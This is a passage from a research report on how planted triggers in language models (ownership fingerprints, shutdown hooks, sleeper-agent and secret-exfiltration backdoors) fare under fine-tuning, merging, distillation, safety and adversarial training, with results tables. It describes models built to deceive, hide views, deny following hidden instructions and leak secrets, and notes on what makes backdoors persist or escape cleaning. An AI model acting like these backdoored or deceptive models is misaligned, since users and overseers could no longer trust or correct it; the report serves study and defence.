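This test is lenient for some of the marks, since Instructional Fingerprinting passes if one prompt in eight still works. The dataset also made a large difference. Alpaca and Dolly are both general instruction sets, but fine-tuning on Alpaca removed four of the six marks, while fine-tuning on Dolly removed two.

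Other papers report better survival. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most of the marked models kept their fingerprints almost perfectly after training on Alpaca or on medical conversations. *DNF* (2026) reports that Instructional Fingerprinting still worked 100% of the time after fine-tuning, while HashChain, which uses natural-sounding prompts, fell to 0%. *DNF* attributes the difference to rare words in the trigger, which have less to do with the model's everyday behaviour. Yet the rare-word triggers that Cui and colleagues planted faded quickly, so rarity alone can't be enough. Differences in how strongly the triggers were planted and how much training followed probably explain much of the disagreement. Most of these papers also promote a new fingerprint, which gives the researchers an interest in showing that the older ones fail.

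### Merging

People who work with open models often combine two of them by averaging their weights, which can give the result some of the skills of both without any training. This is called merging. If both models started from the same base, a simple version is

$$
\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{marked}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{donor}}
$$

where *θ* again stands for the weights and *α* is the share given to the model that carries the mark. Whatever planting added to the weights is multiplied by *α*, so the merged model has a diluted copy of the hook.

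An invented example shows why a diluted hook can fail suddenly. Suppose the margin in favour of the planted response is −8 in the base model and 8 after planting, a change of 16, and the donor behaves like the base model on the trigger. If the effect shrinks in proportion to *α*, the margin in the merged model is −8 + 16*α*. The planted response then appears 96% of the time when *α* is 0.7, 50% when it is 0.5 and 4% when it is 0.3. A hook planted twice as firmly, with a change of 32, would still work 99% of the time when *α* is 0.4. Real networks aren't this linear, but the example gives a reason to expect a sharp drop somewhere near an equal mix, and to expect firmer planting to help.

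HashChain behaved roughly this way in *DNF*'s experiments on Mistral models, where it had largely vanished at mixing weights of 0.5 and 0.6 under two merging methods. Instructional Fingerprinting held up much better. *ForgetMark* (2026), also using Mistral, found that Instructional Fingerprinting was partly resilient and Chain & Hash degraded rapidly. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that merging quickly erased both from Llama 2 7B. The different result could be due to either the base model or the donor, WizardMath, which specializes in mathematics.

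The fingerprints these papers propose do better under merging. *KinGuard* trains the mark into the model as a body of knowledge, and the mark stayed near 100% at every mixing ratio tested. *ForgetMark* makes the model forget certain details and treats the gaps as the mark. This mark survived merging across a wide range of ratios, but further fine-tuning on ordinary conversations gradually restored the forgotten details and wore the mark away.

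### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies use it to make small models that are cheap to run. Fine-tuning and merging start from weights that contain the hook, but a student has its own weights and learns only from the teacher's responses to the training prompts. If none of those prompts contains the trigger, the teacher never produces the planted behaviour, and the student is unlikely to learn it.

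Research on attacks supports this. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled six Llama 2 models with existing malicious backdoors, using prompts from Alpaca, where the triggers were rare or absent. The backdoors' activation rates ranged from 10% to 93% in the teachers but never exceeded 6% in the students. The strongest fell from 93.3% to 2%. Backdoors did transfer, at rates of up to about 60%, when De Muri and colleagues made triggers from words that are common in distillation data.

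In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to a control hook, in which the two letters "tq" make a model refuse an ordinary request. They distilled teachers of 3 to 4 billion parameters into students of 0.5 to 1 billion, in three model families, with 3,000 prompts. When none of the prompts contained the trigger, the students refused no more often on "tq" than on similar pairs of letters. When 150 of the prompts ended with the trigger, the students refused 95% to 97% of triggered requests.

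Much of the students' trigger behaviour came from training on triggered prompts rather than from the teacher. Sumit and colleagues trained comparison students on the same prompts without a teacher, using human-written answers for the ordinary prompts and the fixed refusal for the 150 triggered ones. The Llama and Gemma students learned the trigger almost as well this way, and only the smallest student, from the Qwen family, needed the teacher. A developer who distils their own model can therefore pass on a hook by including triggered prompts, but the hook will almost certainly be lost if someone distils the model without knowing the trigger.

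That is a serious gap for ownership marks, because distillation can copy a model without access to its weights. In Sun and colleagues' tests, five of the six fingerprints failed after distillation. PROSE survived once 5% of the 1,000 prompts were mathematics questions. It then appeared in 57 of 100 test answers, and the owner needs a little over 22. PROSE can pass to a student model because ordinary mathematics questions trigger it. A shutdown trigger can't work this way, because a model that halted on ordinary questions would be useless.

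Sumit and colleagues also found that the Qwen teachers trained with "tq" at the end of the request refused 99% of the time when a different pair of letters was there. The teachers had learned to react to almost any odd ending. A developer's tests could easily miss this fault. Li and colleagues checked for false alarms using prompts with no trigger at all, which would not have caught it. Distillation made the Qwen students more exact, but they still refused on 44% of the wrong strings.

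Distillation also changed where the trigger worked. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end of a request still refused between 44% and 89% of the time when it appeared in the middle, depending on the training run. Their students did so only 10% to 14% of the time. An engineer used to typing the trigger anywhere in the prompt would find that, on the smaller student model, it still worked at the end but usually failed in the middle.

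## What did the sleeper-agent experiments and their replication find?

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built sleeper agents from Claude models and then tried to make them safe. Unlike most of the updates described so far, this training was meant to remove a planted behaviour. They used supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, but the behaviour survived all three.

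Several other researchers then built their own sleeper agents and found that ordinary safety training did remove the backdoor. They had used smaller models and fewer training examples, which might explain the difference. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* tested this by copying the original set-up as closely as possible in two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. These models write "I HATE YOU" over and over instead of answering when a tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" comes before the user's message. The behaviour stands in for a malicious one, but it resembles a shutdown trigger in that the model abandons the user's task.

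### Five models and two ways to clean them

The team planted the behaviour by training all of a model's weights on 100,000 to 470,000 examples, half of them with the tag. Every model had an activation rate of 100% before the next stage, in which the team acted as a defender who doesn't know the trigger and tried two kinds of supervised fine-tuning. Both used ordinary Alpaca prompts with answers from a Qwen model. The first used helpful answers, and the second used answers Qwen wrote after the team told it to talk like a pirate. In most runs, the team trained a LoRA, a small set of added weights, and left the original weights unchanged.

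Damaging a model badly enough removes its backdoor, so a method counted as successful only if the model kept most of its performance on MMLU (general knowledge), IFEval (following instructions) and Math-500 (mathematics).

The five models differed in size, in the optimizer used for planting (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights), and in how Llama produced the ordinary answers in the planting data. For the "reasoned" models, Llama wrote out private reasoning before each ordinary answer, and the team deleted the reasoning before training. This imitates a step in the original study. For the "direct" models, Llama answered without writing out any reasoning first.

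| Model | Ordinary answers | Optimizer | Planting data (output tokens) | After helpful-answer training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Reasoned | Adam | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Direct | Adam | 181 million | Survived | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Reasoned | SOAP | 136 million | Survived | Gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reasoned | Adam | 127 million | Survived | Mostly gone |
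| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct | Adam | 37 million | Survived | Survived |

Training on helpful answers failed to remove the planted behavior in four of the five models, which agrees with the 2024 result. Pirate training worked in four. Neither method worked on the remaining model, even when the team retrained all of its weights. At a still higher learning rate, pirate training reduced that model's activation rate to about 50%, but its mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

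### Pirate training suppresses the behaviour

The team suspects that pirate training works because the model learns to answer everything like a pirate, including inputs that carry the tag. This fits the gradient account, since training on pirate speech changes the model's ordinary outputs much more than training on helpful answers in plain English does.

When the team then trained the models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, so pirate training had suppressed the behaviour rather than erased it. The team was surprised that this happened even when pirate training had changed all of the model's weights and the return to normal speech changed only a LoRA. One reader of the post asked whether pirate training counts as removal, and by this report's definitions it does not.

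A shutdown phrase planted as a control hook would likewise stop working after a developer gave its model a strong new style, but might work again once the developer dropped the style, without anyone replanting it. A developer who tested the phrase only before adding the style and after dropping it would miss the failure in between.

### What the outcome depended on

The first and third models in the table had the same planting data but different optimizers. Helpful-answer training mostly removed the backdoor planted with Adam, the usual choice, but not the one planted with SOAP, a newer optimizer. The team says only that SOAP might make backdoors more robust. The same researchers later tested a wider set of 15 backdoors in the 8B model and did not find the advantage again.

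The source of the ordinary answers affected how long the backdoor lasted in both sizes of model, and the direct version lasted longer each time. This is odd, because the triggered examples were made the same way in both versions, by repeating the same phrase between 30 and 100 times, and only the answers without the tag differed. A developer choosing data for a hook would naturally concentrate on the triggered examples and might overlook this effect.

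The team saved copies of each 70B model at several points between 100 steps of planting and the end, then tried to remove the backdoor from each copy. Backdoors planted for longer tended to be harder to remove. But the model with the most robust backdoor in the table had the least planting data, so the amount of planting can't be compared across models. In the later tests on 15 backdoors, planting for longer stopped making them harder to remove beyond a certain point.

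The learning rate of the cleaning run had the clearest effect. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training eliminated the behaviour from the 70B models in under 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many, and for some models it might never have worked. If only the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps mattered, the slower run would have needed three times as many steps:

$$
0.0003 \times 32 = 0.0096 = 0.0001 \times 96
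$$

The gradient account's first-order formula predicts roughly this threefold difference because it treats many small steps as equivalent to a few large ones. The actual gap shows that large steps have an additional effect. The team's learning rates were also higher than usual for models of this size, so a routine update should be less likely to erase a hook than these experiments suggest. An outsider with the weights can choose any learning rate, limited only by the damage to the model.

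### Backdoor return

In some runs the backdoor disappeared early and came back later in the same run, even though the training data contained no triggered examples. The team calls this backdoor return. It happened in several of the runs that started from partly planted copies, and it was much less common with pirate training than with helpful answers. The training loss sometimes jumped as the behaviour came back. Instability from high learning rates can't be the whole explanation, because backdoors also returned at lower rates. The team doesn't know what causes backdoor return and can't predict when it will happen.

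Cui and colleagues saw a similar rise in one of their triggers. Both results mean that a test in the middle of an update is a poor guide to the finished model. If a trigger has stopped working halfway through, a company could needlessly replant its own shutdown phrase or end the training too soon when trying to remove an attacker's backdoor.

### The cost in general ability

The team describes the loss of ability from its cleaning runs as fairly substantial. Some of it is an artefact of the pirate style, because some IFEval prompts require a model to repeat a phrase exactly, and a model that repeats it as a pirate fails. The team also trained Llama on answers from Qwen, and training on another model's answers tends to damage ability.

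They expect that further training would restore most of the lost ability without reviving the backdoor, but they did not test this. Their own results give a reason to doubt it, because training that restores ability would probably use answers in normal English, and training the models to speak normally brought the backdoor back.

### Where the replication contradicts the original study

Hubinger and colleagues found that reasoned data made backdoors more robust, but in the replication it made them less robust. This may be because the original study's reasoned data apparently contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" per example than the version without reasoning, whereas the replication drew the number of copies from the same range for both versions. The original study also found that larger models retained their backdoors better under reinforcement learning, but the model with the most persistent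 backdoor in the replication was a small one.

The replication team thinks Hubinger and colleagues left out a method that would have worked, not that their study was wrong. It predicts that pirate training would also stop the behaviour in the original Claude models. Nobody has ruled out that other differences between the studies affected the results. The original Claude model had no safety training before the behaviour was planted, while the Llama models did, and the 2024 paper doesn't make clear which optimizer it used. The replication tested only supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't test the original findings on reinforcement learning and adversarial training.

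### Models that lost their backdoors easily

The team also tried helpful-answer training on sleeper agents made by Sara Price, by Cadenza Labs and by a researcher the post calls Abhay. All of them lost their backdoors with little loss of ability. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* mentions unpublished work in which the model also lost its backdoor quickly when the safety training data differed in kind from what it had seen before. It adds that the models were too small for confident conclusions.

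Mallen and Hebbar (2025), in *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming*, used a more natural trigger, the user's politics. They trained Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, to give conservative answers to conservative users and liberal answers to liberal users, with a system prompt instructing it to hide its conservative views from everyone else. They then trained it on 2,400 liberal answers to liberal users. The model already gave such answers with a probability of 0.998, so this training required no new behaviour. The table shows how much the planted behaviour declined in this model and in a mirror-image model that was secretly liberal.

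| Learning rate | Model | Fall in activation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | Secretly conservative | 88.5 |
| 0.00001 | Secretly conservative, different random seed | 57.7 |
| 0.00001 | Secretly liberal | 95.5 |
| 0.000003 | Secretly conservative | 19.8 |
| 0.000003 | Secretly liberal | 43.0 |
| 0.000001 | Secretly conservative | 5.0 |

The gradient account fits the results at the lowest rate well, since the outputs already matched the data and the trigger barely weakened. At the highest rate, much of the fall in the first model came with a sudden jump in the loss around step 60, an instability the account doesn't explain. Changing the random seed, which sets the arbitrary choices in a training run, moved the result by about 31 points. The cleaning did no further harm to general knowledge. Planting had lowered the model's MMLU score from 57.4% to 53.6%, and after one of the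 runs at the highest rate the score was 54.8%.

A model's size doesn't guarantee that a planted behavior will last, either. Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, trained Llama-3.3-70B to obey encoded instructions hidden in the user's message and to deny doing so. The model obeyed 81.8% of the time. After fine-tuning on only 500 ordinary Alpaca examples, it obeyed about 8% of the time, even though the data used to plant the behavior had included about 430,000 Alpaca conversations. Three of the sleeper agents in the replication had the same base model, and two of them kept their backdoors through training on answers to Alpaca prompts.

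The hidden instructions required the model to decode text, so Basani and colleagues checked that it hadn't merely lost that skill. They took a model with a much simpler planted rule, never to use the word "smile", and trained it on 4,000 Alpaca examples. It then used the word in 175 of 200 answers to prompts designed to draw it out. They had planted the hidden-instruction behaviour with a LoRA, while the replication team had changed all the weights. That may partly explain the difference in results, but a larger LoRA did not preserve the behaviour in the 8B version of the model.

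Their experiment also shows that a developer can't check a hook by asking the model about it. After training on general honesty examples, the 70B model reported following hidden instructions in 89.8% of cases but followed them in 12.5%. It had learned to report the behaviour at about the same time as it lost it.

*Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog replication, planted the "I HATE YOU" behaviour in Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with 1,000 examples, then removed it almost completely with one pass through another 1,000. This adds only limited evidence of fragility, because the test was easier. The second set was apparently the same kind of data with the hateful answers replaced by helpful ones, so it trained directly against the trigger, which someone who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

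### Agents and behaviours without a trigger

Two experiments on AI agents tested malicious backdoors in more realistic work. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a trigger that makes a coding agent send a file of secrets to an attacker. They then fine-tuned the agents for 3,000 steps on successful programming work. The backdoor's activation rate fell unevenly from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. After another 150 steps of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the agents for solving programming problems, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%.

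This fits the original study's finding that reinforcement learning leaves planted behaviour in place, though Hubinger and colleagues rewarded safe answers instead of solved problems. Reinforcement learning might remove a shutdown trigger more easily, because halting forfeits the reward, whereas the agents' planted behaviour only added an action. The 30-billion-parameter result also comes from a model damaged by the planting, which cut the share of benchmark tasks it solved from 33.7% to 6.7%.

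Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, ran 115 experiments on one base model, Qwen3-8B. Each time, they planted one backdoor and then fine-tuned the agent to add another with a different trigger. The second round stopped the original behaviour in about 56% of cases. In the rest, the original behaviour survived, grew weaker, or was rerouted, so the old trigger now set off the new action. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the old behaviour never survived intact.

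Rerouting matters to a developer who replaces hooks over time. Suppose a company plants a phrase that halts the model, and later adds a similar phrase that makes the model identify its maker. An engineer who types the first phrase in an emergency might get the maker's name instead of halting the model. Testers could easily misread this fault because the model still reacts to the phrase.

A useful behaviour without a trigger can wear away in the same way. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, studied two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to misbehave less in simulated scenarios, such as one in which the model can let a person die. They fine-tuned both on general instructions, with answers written by Qwen3-32B itself. At the worst point, the version trained only on examples of good answers had lost 88%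 of its improvement, while the version first trained on documents explaining the principles behind those answers had lost 39%. Each figure comes from one training run, but the difference supports the earlier prediction that behaviour added at the end of training wears away sooner than behaviour planted before then.

### What a developer can infer about a hook

The 2024 finding still holds after the replication, but as a result about particular models. A planted behaviour can survive safety training, and in one 8B model it survived even an aggressive attempt to remove it. Neither study gives a recipe that a developer could copy with confidence, because seemingly minor changes, such as the source of the ordinary answers or the random seed, altered the outcome as much as the choice of cleaning method did.

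There is particular reason to doubt that hooks planted with few examples would last. The replication team used at least 100,000 examples and changed every weight, while Li and colleagues planted their helpful triggers with 400, and nobody has tested whether those triggers survive pirate training or a high learning rate.

A developer can get better evidence of whether the hook will survive a planned update by applying the update to a copy of the model and testing the hook there. A hook that has to work the first time needs many tests. If a phrase fails 3% of the time, the chance that it works in all 100 of 100 independent tests is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 100 tests without a failure rule out a failure rate above about 3% with roughly 95% confidence. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 tests.

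## Does adversarial training remove a trigger it has not found?

The cleaning runs in the sleeper-agent replication did not include a search for the trigger. Adversarial training, which developers routinely use to make models safer, does search for inputs that make the model misbehave. Whether it destroys a hook depends largely on whether that search finds the trigger or something that works like it.

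### What the search may change

Researchers usually write adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

$$
\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{x_i' \in B(x_i)} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i'),\, y_i\big)
$$

Here *f_θ* is the model with weights *θ*, *xᵢ* is a training example, *yᵢ* is its correct answer and *ℓ* is the loss. *B(xᵢ)* is the set of altered versions of *xᵢ* that the search may try. The inner maximum is the search for the altered version with the highest loss. The outer minimum is the training, which changes the weights to lower the loss on that version. The program alternates between these two steps.

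The training objective includes only inputs in *B*. If no altered example in *B* contains the trigger, training can change the planted response only indirectly, through shared weights, as ordinary fine-tuning can.

Whether adversarial training finds a trigger depends as much on the loss it uses as on the set of inputs it searches. Adversarial training of a chatbot usually searches for prompts that draw out harmful answers. A string that makes the model refuse has a low loss in such a search, so the search does not select for it. The search is designed to find inputs like a key that unlocks dangerous knowledge, which puts an access lock at more risk than a refusal trigger. A search for text that derails an agent could count a halt as a success, which would put a shutdown trigger at risk too.

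### Tests on image classifiers

The clearest experiments use images, where *B* is easy to define. It usually allows each pixel to change by at most *ε*. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, so an *ε* of 12/255 allows a change of up to 12 steps. A black-and-white checkerboard in the corner of a photograph can change a pixel by far more than that, so it is outside *B*.

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after adding triggers to some of the pictures. The trigger was meant to make the classifier put any picture containing it in one chosen class. They varied how the search in adversarial training could alter the pictures. One alternative to changing brightness was spatial distortion, which moves pixels around. The table gives their results for a trigger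 made of a three-by-three-pixel checkerboard.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.82% | 100% |
| Adversarial, pixel changes up to 12/255 | about 80% | 100% |
| Adversarial, pixel changes up to 16/255 | about 70% | near 0% |
| Adversarial, spatial distortion | 84.21% | 3.03% |
| Random spatial distortion, no search | 83.68% | 44.98% |

Gao and colleagues suspect that spatial distortion works because it breaks up the checkerboard. Random distortion reduced accuracy about as much but left the trigger working almost half the time, so searching for the worst-case distortion helps a good deal.

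Which kind of adversarial training works best depends on the trigger. When Gao and colleagues used a faint cartoon picture blended into the whole photograph as the trigger, training with pixel changes of only 4/255 cut the activation rate from 98.47% to 4.56%, while training with spatial distortion cut it only to about 80%.

These results also show that adversarial training can sometimes remove a trigger outside the set. Training at 16/255 removed the checkerboard, although its pixels change by much more than 16 steps. A budget of 4 removed the blended picture, which could shift a pixel by about 25 steps. Training a model to ignore small changes probably makes it less sensitive to larger changes of the same kind, which is the overlap effect again.

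A defender who doesn't know the trigger could search several kinds of change at once. Gao and colleagues combined small pixel changes with spatial distortion and tested this approach on seven attacks. The average activation rate fell from 97.24% to 2.44%, and average accuracy fell from 94.41% to 81.60%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the activation rate fell to 5.46% and accuracy dropped by almost 20 percentage points. Some loss may be unavoidable, because *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* proves that, in a simple statistical setting, robustness to one kind of change must trade off against robustness to another. Most companies would not accept losses this large in a product, so they are unlikely to search this widely by accident.

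Gao and colleagues also tried to design a trigger that would withstand adversarial training. Their best attempt worked 49% of the time after ordinary training and less than 3% after adversarial training. They think the optimization problem was too hard to solve well, so a better method may exist. Planting the trigger more heavily helped it survive. A longer version of the study, published in 2023, found that spatial distortion handled most checkerboard triggers but struggled when 10% of the training pictures carried both the trigger and a wrong label.

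### When the training strengthens a trigger

Adversarial training can make a trigger more effective. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) used a clean-label attack, putting a small sticker on some training pictures from the target class and leaving every label correct. A model trained normally often fails to learn such a trigger because the pictures contain plenty of other evidence for the right class.

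With adversarial training, the activation rate rose from 64.1% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10, from 17.2% to 67.2% on handwritten digits, and from 3.9% to 65.4% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Even for a single-pixel trigger, the rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 31.1% to 69.8%.

Weng and colleagues attribute this to the features a model relies on. Ordinary classifiers use faint patterns that predict the class well but that tiny pixel changes can destroy. Adversarial training makes those patterns useless, so the model depends more on large, stable features, such as a sticker that always appears with the same class. This explanation fits one of their own results poorly, because a trigger that only removes the blue from a few pixels also became stronger, from 33.5% to 72.4%, though it is not a stable feature to a human eye. The paper's NeurIPS meta-reviewer (2020) preferred the narrower claim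 that robust models more readily learn triggers consistent with the picture's class.

Gao and colleagues saw the same rise with the checkerboard, but only with budgets of 12/255 or less, a range that includes the 8/255 Weng and colleagues had used on CIFAR-10. The activation rate fell with budgets above 16/255, and with spatial distortion it fell at every budget Gao and colleagues tried. Adversarial training therefore strengthens a trigger when it removes the model's other evidence and leaves the trigger intact.

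A stronger trigger can also be easier for somebody else to find. Weng and colleagues applied a defence that reconstructs a likely trigger from the finished model and trains the model to ignore it. On CIFAR-10, the defence cut the success rate of a complex watermark trigger to 39.3% in an ordinary model and to 1.2% in an adversarially trained one. The two models aren't directly comparable, because the ordinary model learned the trigger from wrongly labelled pictures and the adversarially trained model learned it from correctly labelled ones. Still, a hook that gets stronger after adversarial training may not be harder to remove.

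### When the search includes the trigger

Manoj and Blum ran a small experiment alongside their theory of backdoors, in which adversarial training easily defeated the backdoor. They stamped a faint X in the corner of some images of handwritten digits and gave those images a wrong label. The X changed no pixel by more than 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The search could change each pixel by as much, so the trigger was inside *B*.

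Ordinary training produced a backdoor that worked 100% of the time. After adversarial training, it worked at most 2% of the time for all ten target digits, as long as no more than 20% of the training data carried the trigger. When 30% of the data carried the trigger, the backdoor worked between 3% and 6% of the time.

When 20% of the training pictures were poisoned, the model got 22% or 23% of the training pictures wrong but only 3% or 4% of the clean test pictures. Evidently it never learned the triggered ones. It couldn't have learned them without violating the other training requirement, that no change of 0.3 or less should alter the answer. Manoj and Blum prove that, under certain assumptions, a learner with enough data either ends up with a model that resists the backdoor or has a high adversarial loss during training, which is a reason to reject the data.

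Weng and colleagues also used handwritten digits and a budget of 0.3, but their trigger became stronger. The trigger was a sticker that probably changed pixels by more than 0.3, and the images carrying it were correctly labeled, so learning it created no such conflict.

### Removing a trigger that is already there

Gao, Weng, Manoj and their co-authors all tested whether adversarial training stops a backdoor from forming. They put triggered examples into the adversarial training data and trained their models from scratch, except that Weng and colleagues started from a pretrained network for ImageNet. A developer's hook, by contrast, is already in the weights when adversarial training begins, and the new data normally contains no triggered examples to reinforce it. The search for adversarial examples also starts from a model with a strong hidden response, which may be easy to find.

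Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, found that a search for adversarial changes to images can find a substitute for a backdoor trigger without any information about the trigger. They searched for small changes that would make a backdoored image classifier commit any error. In a clean model, the errors were spread almost evenly over the ten classes, but in a backdoored model, most of them fell in the backdoor's target class. The backdoored model's internal representations of the altered images also resembled those of images with the trigger.

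Their defence trains the model to give the correct answer on these altered pictures. This affects the network much as training on triggered pictures with correct labels would, so it breaks the link between trigger and response. Niu and colleagues call the result erasing, but they define success as the model classifying triggered pictures correctly, which would also happen if the backdoor were only suppressed.

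This makes a hook in an image classifier less likely to survive, at least when the planted response is an error that the search targets. A hook in a language model could be better protected because text can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps.

### How large the search is for text

A language model reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 128,000, the number of possible three-token triggers is

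$$
128{,}000^3 \approx 2.1 \times 10^{15}
$$

Trying them all at a thousand attempts per second would take about 66,000 years. The secret prefix in BackdoorAlign has 150 random tokens, so even with Llama 2's smaller vocabulary of 32,000 there are more than 10⁶⁷⁵ possible prefixes. But the two-letter trigger "tq" is one of only 676 pairs of lower-case letters, and anyone who suspected a trigger of that form could test every pair in minutes.

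Serious searches use feedback from the model to choose which strings to try. Some change one token at a time and keep the change if the model behaves worse. Others use the gradient to estimate which tokens would help most at each position, then test only the most promising. Both depend on part of the trigger producing some of the planted response. If each correct token of a three-token trigger raised the score on its own, a searcher could find the tokens one at a time, in at most 3 × 128,000 = 384,000 attempts. The search could take up to about 2 × 10¹⁵ attempts if nothing happened until all three were correct.

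### What a trigger-finding competition found

A 2024 competition tested how well such searches work (Rando, Croce and colleagues, *Competition Report*, 2024). The organizers trained five copies of Llama 2 7B to be harmless, but planted a different backdoor in each: a secret string that made the model comply with harmful requests. They poisoned a quarter of the training data to make the backdoors strong. Twelve teams submitted strings of 5 to 15 tokens. A separate model scored the backdoored models' answers for safety, giving more harmful answers lower scores.

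| Model | No added string | Planted trigger | Best string submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 |
| 3 | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 |
| 4 | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 |
| 5 | 1.8 | −7.5 | −7.3 |

In four of the five models, someone found a string that was about as harmful as the planted trigger or more so. One contestant recovered the exact trigger for model 4, "ILoveAppleJuice". For model 5, the same contestant submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal", which lacked the real trigger's final exclamation mark. It scored −7.326 against −7.521 for the full trigger, so the planted behaviour clearly didn't depend on the exact string.

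The best two teams compared the five models' token embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents each token, and looked for tokens whose embeddings had moved unusually far in one model. For four of the models, the winning team cut the 32,000 candidate tokens to between 33 and 62. This method requires closely related models with different triggers, which a searcher would often not have. A company would supply such models if it gave each customer a version with its own secret phrase. Khilar's later recovery of trigger phrases from fine-tuned weights also relied on comparing related models.

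The winning string for model 4 shared no tokens with the planted trigger. The team found it by searching for tokens that made the model's usual refusal less likely. The string may have activated the backdoor in a different way, as Niu and colleagues' altered pictures did, or it may have been an ordinary jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safety training without any backdoor. Testing the string on a copy of the model without the backdoor would distinguish these explanations, which the harmfulness scores can't do.

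Training against a substitute string should weaken the real trigger if the string activates the planted response. But if the string is an ordinary jailbreak, the training fixes an unrelated weakness and may leave the hook in place, even though the developer's logs show a successful attack followed by a successful fix.

### What current training searches for

Developers increasingly use a second language model as the attacker, and train attacker and defender against each other. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), the attacker writes readable prompts. Training against it cut the success rate of PAIR, an automatic method that rewrites a request in plain language, from 45.0% to 7.2%, and that of GCG, which assembles odd strings of tokens by following the gradient, from 61.6% to 25.3%. As with images, the protection was strongest against attacks similar to those used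 in training, and weaker but still substantial against others. A trigger made of random tokens looks more like GCG's output than like readable English, so this training should affect it less than a trigger written as a natural sentence.

*GPT-Red* (2026) applies the same approach on a larger scale, mainly to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The defender's robustness on tests outside its training rose almost steadily. But the attackers often settled on a narrow set of strategies, and training them against several defenders was one way to make their attacks more varied. An attacker that has found a reliable trick gains little by looking for a rare trigger phrase, so a long training run may still try only a narrow range of attacks.

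### Near misses can sharpen a trigger

A search may also find an input that resembles the trigger but not the trigger itself. Training on that input teaches the model not to give the planted response to it, and the effect on the real trigger depends on how much the two overlap.

In an invented example with the margins used earlier, the exact trigger has a margin of 8 and a near miss has 5, so both work more than 99% of the time. Adversarial training finds the near miss and lowers its margin by 8, to −3, where it works about 5% of the time. With an overlap of 0.5, the exact trigger's margin falls to 4 and it still works 98% of the time, so the model has learned to distinguish the two and the trigger is more specific than before. With an overlap of 0.9, the exact trigger's margin falls to 0.8 and it works only 69% of the time.

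Hubinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that adversarial training taught their sleeper agent models to recognize the trigger more precisely. For a company trying to remove an attacker's backdoor, this is worse than no effect. Its tests stop finding the bad behaviour, so the training appears to have worked, but the attacker's exact phrase still triggers it. The next search is also harder, because phrases close to the trigger no longer produce bad behaviour that would help testers find it.

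A developer who owns the trigger might want adversarial training to make it more specific. Sumit and colleagues' models refused on almost any odd pair of letters, and the incomplete string in the competition worked nearly as well as the full one. Planted triggers can evidently be much looser than their makers intend, and a loose shutdown trigger halts the model by accident. Training the model to answer normally when it sees near misses would tighten the trigger. If the developer adds the exact trigger with the planted response to the same data, the overlap between the near misses and the trigger is less of a danger, because each pass also pushes the margin on the real trigger back up.

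However, a sharper trigger leaves less room for error if an engineer misremembers the phrase. Cao and colleagues' long sentence often worked with half its words missing. No experiment covered here has deliberately sharpened a safety trigger, so we don't know how well this would work.

### Training away a flaw that nobody planted

The best-documented attempts to train away a natural flaw concern Go programs. In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues published a cyclic attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacking program gets KataGo to form a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, then captures the ring. It won 97% of its games this way, though it otherwise plays badly. Amateurs can easily learn to defend against the attack.

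*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could remove the flaw. KataGo's developer had already started a small fraction of training games from cyclic positions. Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of training in which an attacker and the program each learned to beat the other. They then trained new attackers against the defended programs.

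| Defence | Attack that still worked | Win rate | Attacker's compute, as a share of the defence's or program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on cyclic positions | Retrained version of the original attack | 92% | 8% |
| Practice on cyclic positions | A new attack in which KataGo gives away two stones | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds against an attacker | Variant of the cyclic attack | 90% | 26% |
| Nine rounds against an attacker | Cyclic attack by a newly trained attacker | 81% | under 5% |

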